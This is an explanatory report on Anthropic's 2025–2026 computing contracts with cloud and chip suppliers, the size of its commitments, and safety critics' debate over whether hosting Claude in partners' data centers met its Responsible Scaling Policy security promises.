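The partnership left the industry less divided into rival camps. Microsoft and Nvidia, two of OpenAI's biggest backers, now also backed Anthropic, its main competitor. Anthropic was now renting computing power from Microsoft, OpenAI's most important cloud partner. Two weeks earlier, after revising its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI had turned to Amazon, Anthropic's most important cloud partner, for computing power.

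The partnership fits Semafor's description of Microsoft as avoiding dependence on any one developer while building its own models. Microsoft still had far more at stake in OpenAI, where its holding was worth about $135 billion.

The partnership gave Nvidia a way to win back some of Anthropic's business, as Anthropic was turning to Google's and Amazon's chips for its largest projects. It also eased the two companies' public quarrel. Jensen Huang now praised Anthropic's "seminal work in AI safety" and said Nvidia's engineers loved Claude Code.

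Anthropic's most immediate commercial gain was wider availability for Claude. The companies called Claude the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on all three large clouds. A business that already used Amazon or Google could add Claude without taking on another supplier, while OpenAI's API was still largely confined to Azure. Offering Claude through Azure also led to a dispute about the security of Microsoft's data centers.

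By October 2026 Anthropic had added AMD's GPUs to the three kinds of chip it already used. This variety gives it some bargaining power over new orders, which it can place with other suppliers, but much less over existing orders, because it owes minimum payments to all three large clouds.

The suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic in return. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. Zinner reports ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, although each company can waive its own cap. The suppliers' influence comes mainly from the capacity and credit they provide. Axios warned that further deals of this kind could attract the attention of antitrust regulators.

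The cloud companies have also come to depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon makes up about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September 2026.

### Why Anthropic had to buy more in 2026

The November purchases did not give Anthropic enough computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

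Timing was part of the problem. The first known rent on a Fluidstack building began in July 2026, and the minimum payments to Microsoft did not start until November. Meanwhile, third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

Anthropic had also planned cautiously, around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Amodei explained at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Planning for low growth leaves a company short of capacity whenever growth is close to its central forecast, and Anthropic made up the shortfall with expensive short-term capacity.

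Anthropic signed much larger contracts with Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April. In May it turned to SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which trains its own Grok models in the Colossus data centers. Anthropic first took more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, according to Verdict. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October, further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion.

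The table uses Sean's figures for the three large clouds and Zinner's for SpaceX.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average yearly cost | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
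| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. Either company can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then drop the capacity if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take it back for Grok. At full capacity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX, a competitor, more than five times as much per year as its average annual minimum commitment to Microsoft.

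Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider in November 2025, but a year later Google had the larger minimum commitment. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity, which Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

### How much Anthropic has promised in total

News reports published within three weeks of each other gave totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $389.9 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the gap comes from what each total includes.

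| Total | Account | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn, 26 October 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn, 26 October | All major cloud purchases, including smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of signed deals, plus the estimate for TPUs from 2028 |
| About $750 billion | Kahn and Bishop, 26–27 October | Computing deals, including chip leases |
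| $895.4 billion | Rijo and Sean, from the 2 November amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the 10 November amendment | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute |

The $389.9 billion that Kahn describes as a minimum equals the October minimums for the three large clouds plus the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX, so Anthropic could owe less if either side ended the SpaceX agreements early. The October minimum for Google was $114.5 billion and rose to $121.3 billion a week later.

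The $900.9 billion figure is the latest and most complete, but it also combines different kinds of commitment. Zinner cautions that the total of the disclosed amounts is not what Anthropic must pay regardless of use, because some agreements allow cancellation and others depend on delivery. Sean reports that Anthropic left the estimate for later TPUs out of its table of obligations. If the $900.9 billion also excludes that estimate, Anthropic's planned spending exceeds $1 trillion.

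About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The Microsoft minimum is 5% of the total. Adding the full $50 billion of the Fluidstack plan would bring the November 2025 purchases to just over a tenth of the spending Anthropic had promised by a year later.

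## How observers focused on AI safety responded

The most detailed safety criticism of the November 2025 agreements concerned the risk that Claude could be stolen. It came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued that Anthropic had probably broken its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centers. He published the post on 18 November, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the argument was about what the policy meant by "insider".

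### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force in November 2025, describes the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more capable.

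Level three, ASL-3, has two parts. The Deployment Standard makes it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Security Standard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where Anthropic cannot monitor it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a hacking campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about thirty organizations. Anthropic could disrupt the campaign because the attackers were using its own service.

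Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It was not sure the model needed that standard, but the RSP allowed it to apply a higher one as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) lists the security controls it had planned, including requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

Under the Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed the attackers this covered.

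| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups and terrorists | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it |
| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |

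Anthropic did not exclude sophisticated insiders until 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision. Before that, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. About a week after the revision, it announced that ASL-3 was in force, and a critic on LessWrong accused it of weakening its requirements at the last minute. Another critic doubted that Anthropic could keep its remaining promise, because criminal hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account.

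### Habryka's argument

Habryka reasoned that model weights are only as secure as the companies hosting them. Because customers could use Claude through Amazon and Google in many regions, and now through Microsoft, he inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centers belonging to all three. Each company's staff would have physical control of the machines running Claude, so he thought a competent team could obtain the weights if a senior executive wanted them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for those of its hosts, so he concluded that it was probably breaking that promise.

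He did not think the hosts were among the ten or so very capable groups that the policy excluded, because theft by a host would need neither state backing nor new hacking techniques. He also argued that if Amazon and Google were on the list, many other organizations with similar skills would belong there too, bringing the total well above ten.

The evidence for the breach was indirect, as Habryka had no inside knowledge of how the data centers protected Claude. He relied partly on a technical report in which Anthropic described the measures needed to protect a model from the operator of its data center. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the report as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet have them all. But Anthropic could have negotiated special protections that outsiders did not know about.

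Most of the argument predates the Microsoft deal. Habryka had sent Anthropic a similar report one or two months earlier, when the concern was Amazon and Google. In a postscript, he wrote that the breach had probably become much worse that day. He thought Microsoft's data centers were substantially less secure than Amazon's and Google's, which might let in outside attackers as well, but he stressed that he was "really not confident of this".

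He decided to publish after reading a comment by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2025) reproduces the exchange in *AI #143*, an issue of an AI newsletter. Brundage wrote that Anthropic "no longer has a v. clear story on information security", at least none that he understood, because it was using every cloud it could, including Microsoft's, "generally considered the worst of the big three". He thought OpenAI had the same problem. A former Azure intern replied that Microsoft's precautions had been very strict. Brundage said he was not a security expert and was repeating the view of better-informed people, who usually cited Microsoft's past breaches. Neither of them said much about the machines that would run Claude.

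### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any of the companies Habryka named. He would not discuss individual partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could take the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the revision put the threat out of scope.

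The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data center even if that standard didn't cover everyone who works there. Mowshowitz interpreted Clinton this way, and counted insiders at the three hosts as three more risks that Anthropic had accepted.

### Who counts as an insider

Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends first on whether a host's staff can be insiders. Habryka thought the word plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors as well. He had asked roughly five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none shared Karnofsky's reading. (Claude and Google's Gemini sided with him too, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence of what a policy's writers meant.)

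Karnofsky said that the definition of an insider from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was closer to his own reading. He argued that people with authorized access form a natural category wherever they work, because they are hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. A commenter who searched a well-known report on securing model weights found one phrase that might include people outside the company, but nearly every other mention of insiders was about employees.

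The wording of the RSP fits Habryka's narrower reading of "insider" better. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and another passage requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. This passage treats hosts as outside parties whose safeguards Anthropic has to check. But it does not expressly rule out counting some of their staff as insiders, and Karnofsky's broader use of the word is common in security work.

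Habryka estimated that the broad reading of the definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside Anthropic's promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He had assumed that sophisticated insiders were people with that authorization, but the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Even after asking around, he was unsure why the policy used that wording.

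This clarification made the exemption much smaller. A technician or manager who can reach the machines but is not authorized to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover theft by that person. Karnofsky accepted this, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

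The disagreement then turned to whether the hosts' technical defenses would work. Another commenter argued that good cloud providers design their systems so that no employee can reach a customer's data, and cited an outside review of Amazon's system that found no gaps in that claim. The review is better evidence than either side's general impressions, but it covers only Amazon and is most relevant to access by individual employees. Habryka was worried about a team with an executive's backing and full control of the hardware, and he still believed ordinary data centers could not withstand that. By the end, he thought hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

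Anthropic has published too little about its arrangements with its hosts to settle whether it kept its promise. It probably did under the broad definition, but that definition makes the promise much weaker than most readers would have thought. Whether it complied under the narrower definition depends on security controls that outsiders cannot inspect.

### How much the risk mattered

Habryka thought an attempted theft was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which the company had risked for a smaller gain.

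Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed or that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. On social media, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. Habryka replied that Anthropic had made specific promises about classes of attacker and had not exempted those who probably wouldn't try.

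He did not think that hosting Claude this way was very reckless, and was unsure whether strong security at Anthropic was good for the world. He suggested that weak security might discourage companies from racing, because a rival could steal the result of an expensive training run. His main concern was "the RSP meaning anything at all". He wanted people to know if the policy did not predict what Anthropic would do, so that they would push for rules that did not depend on a company policing itself.

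Mowshowitz was uneasy about the added risk but accepted it for the time being. He considered Azure clearly the most vulnerable of the three clouds to outside attackers, and noted that each new host gave both outsiders and insiders more places to attack. He found the risk from a rogue Microsoft executive tolerable, given what else such a person could do, including obtaining OpenAI's GPT-5.1 more easily. He thought the risk would no longer be acceptable at ASL-4, the next AI safety level.

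### What the 2026 policy changed

Habryka had proposed that Anthropic openly exempt the large cloud providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define the word. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the RSP. He also said the dispute had made him doubt that such a detailed policy was a good idea.

Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite on 24 February 2026. It does not mention insiders or hosting companies in its summaries of that version and the next three, up to May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced public safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and has an appendix of notes on the ASLs. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same basic structure. There is no clear sign that the rewrite resolved the dispute over the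 definition.

The rewrite also left Mowshowitz's hope for ASL-4 with little support. Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and later levels "largely undefined" until it knew more about the models they would cover. Clinton had said only that Anthropic would "eventually" treat cloud deployments differently at those levels.

### Reactions to the deals themselves

Mowshowitz called the Microsoft and Nvidia partnership "a big deal" and thought people were underreacting to it. He said Anthropic had been "rather conspicuously avoiding Nvidia" and would now help the chipmaker with its engineering. This somewhat overstates the change, because Anthropic already used Nvidia's chips, though its largest orders had gone to Amazon and Google. He expected the deal to strengthen all three companies commercially, and expected Nvidia to soften its political attacks on Anthropic once it had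 $10 billion invested there.

The Fluidstack plan appears to have drawn little comment from safety-focused writers. Mowshowitz does not mention it in his discussion of the partnership, and Habryka names only the three large clouds in his post. Habryka's reasoning seems to apply to Fluidstack too, although he did not make the connection. Anthropic leases the chips at those sites and can specify the buildings, which may give it more say over security than it has in a shared cloud. But Fluidstack's staff run the equipment, and the company is much younger than Microsoft and has a shorter record.

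### The charge of racing

The purchases also relate to an older complaint that Anthropic, a company founded on safety, is speeding up the race to build more powerful AI. Some critics in the effective altruism movement, where Anthropic found many of its early supporters, say it now behaves like any other leading developer. One participant in the LessWrong debate guessed that people at Anthropic knew they had promised more security than they could deliver, but that competitive pressure was too strong.

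*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) makes a similar charge about the RSP. In the first version, published in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of levels implied a commitment to "pause the scaling" of models if safety measures fell behind. The essay says Anthropic then loosened the policy in stages, and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". It also notes that Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if competitors did not match them. The rising valuations prove little by themselves, since Anthropic's value was climbing throughout those years.

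Anthropic responds that safety researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers appear only in them, and that if it stopped alone, others would take the lead. In June 2026 it argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt the development of the most advanced models, R&D World reported. Anthropic wanted other developers around the world to agree, and it wanted a way to enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It made the suggestion days after filing confidentially to go public, and critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing their dangers.

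How much the November purchases sped up the AI race depends on what would have happened to the chips otherwise. Computing power was in short supply, so another developer would probably have rented much of the Azure capacity if Anthropic had not. The criticism that Anthropic sped up the race applies more to the Fluidstack plan, because Anthropic's long-term payments help finance new data centers, which add to the total supply.

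### Whether fixed payments make it harder to slow down

If Anthropic slowed down, it would still owe its minimum payments, so its bills would stay largely the same while its models fell behind and customers left for competitors. That gives it a financial reason not to slow down. This is an inference from the contracts, and Anthropic has not given the payments as a reason for continuing.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He described its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and wrote that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. On this account, fear of competitors would push Anthropic forward even if it owed its suppliers nothing. He also thought Anthropic understated in the filing how much it was willing to sacrifice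 for safety.

A month later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and smaller-scale research continued.

The delay shows that the contracts do not prevent a short pause. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 works out to about $8 billion for six weeks. The delay probably cost far less than that, because Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It had also been short of capacity and had plenty of cash.

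A pause of a year or more would be a harder test. Anthropic could let its expensive short-term capacity lapse and give notice to SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could exit both SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027. The firm also counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027, so canceling these arrangements would bring little relief in the first year.

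The minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would continue throughout. An agreement among all the leading developers would reduce the risk of losing customers to a rival, but the payments would still be due unless the suppliers agreed to renegotiate or a government intervened.
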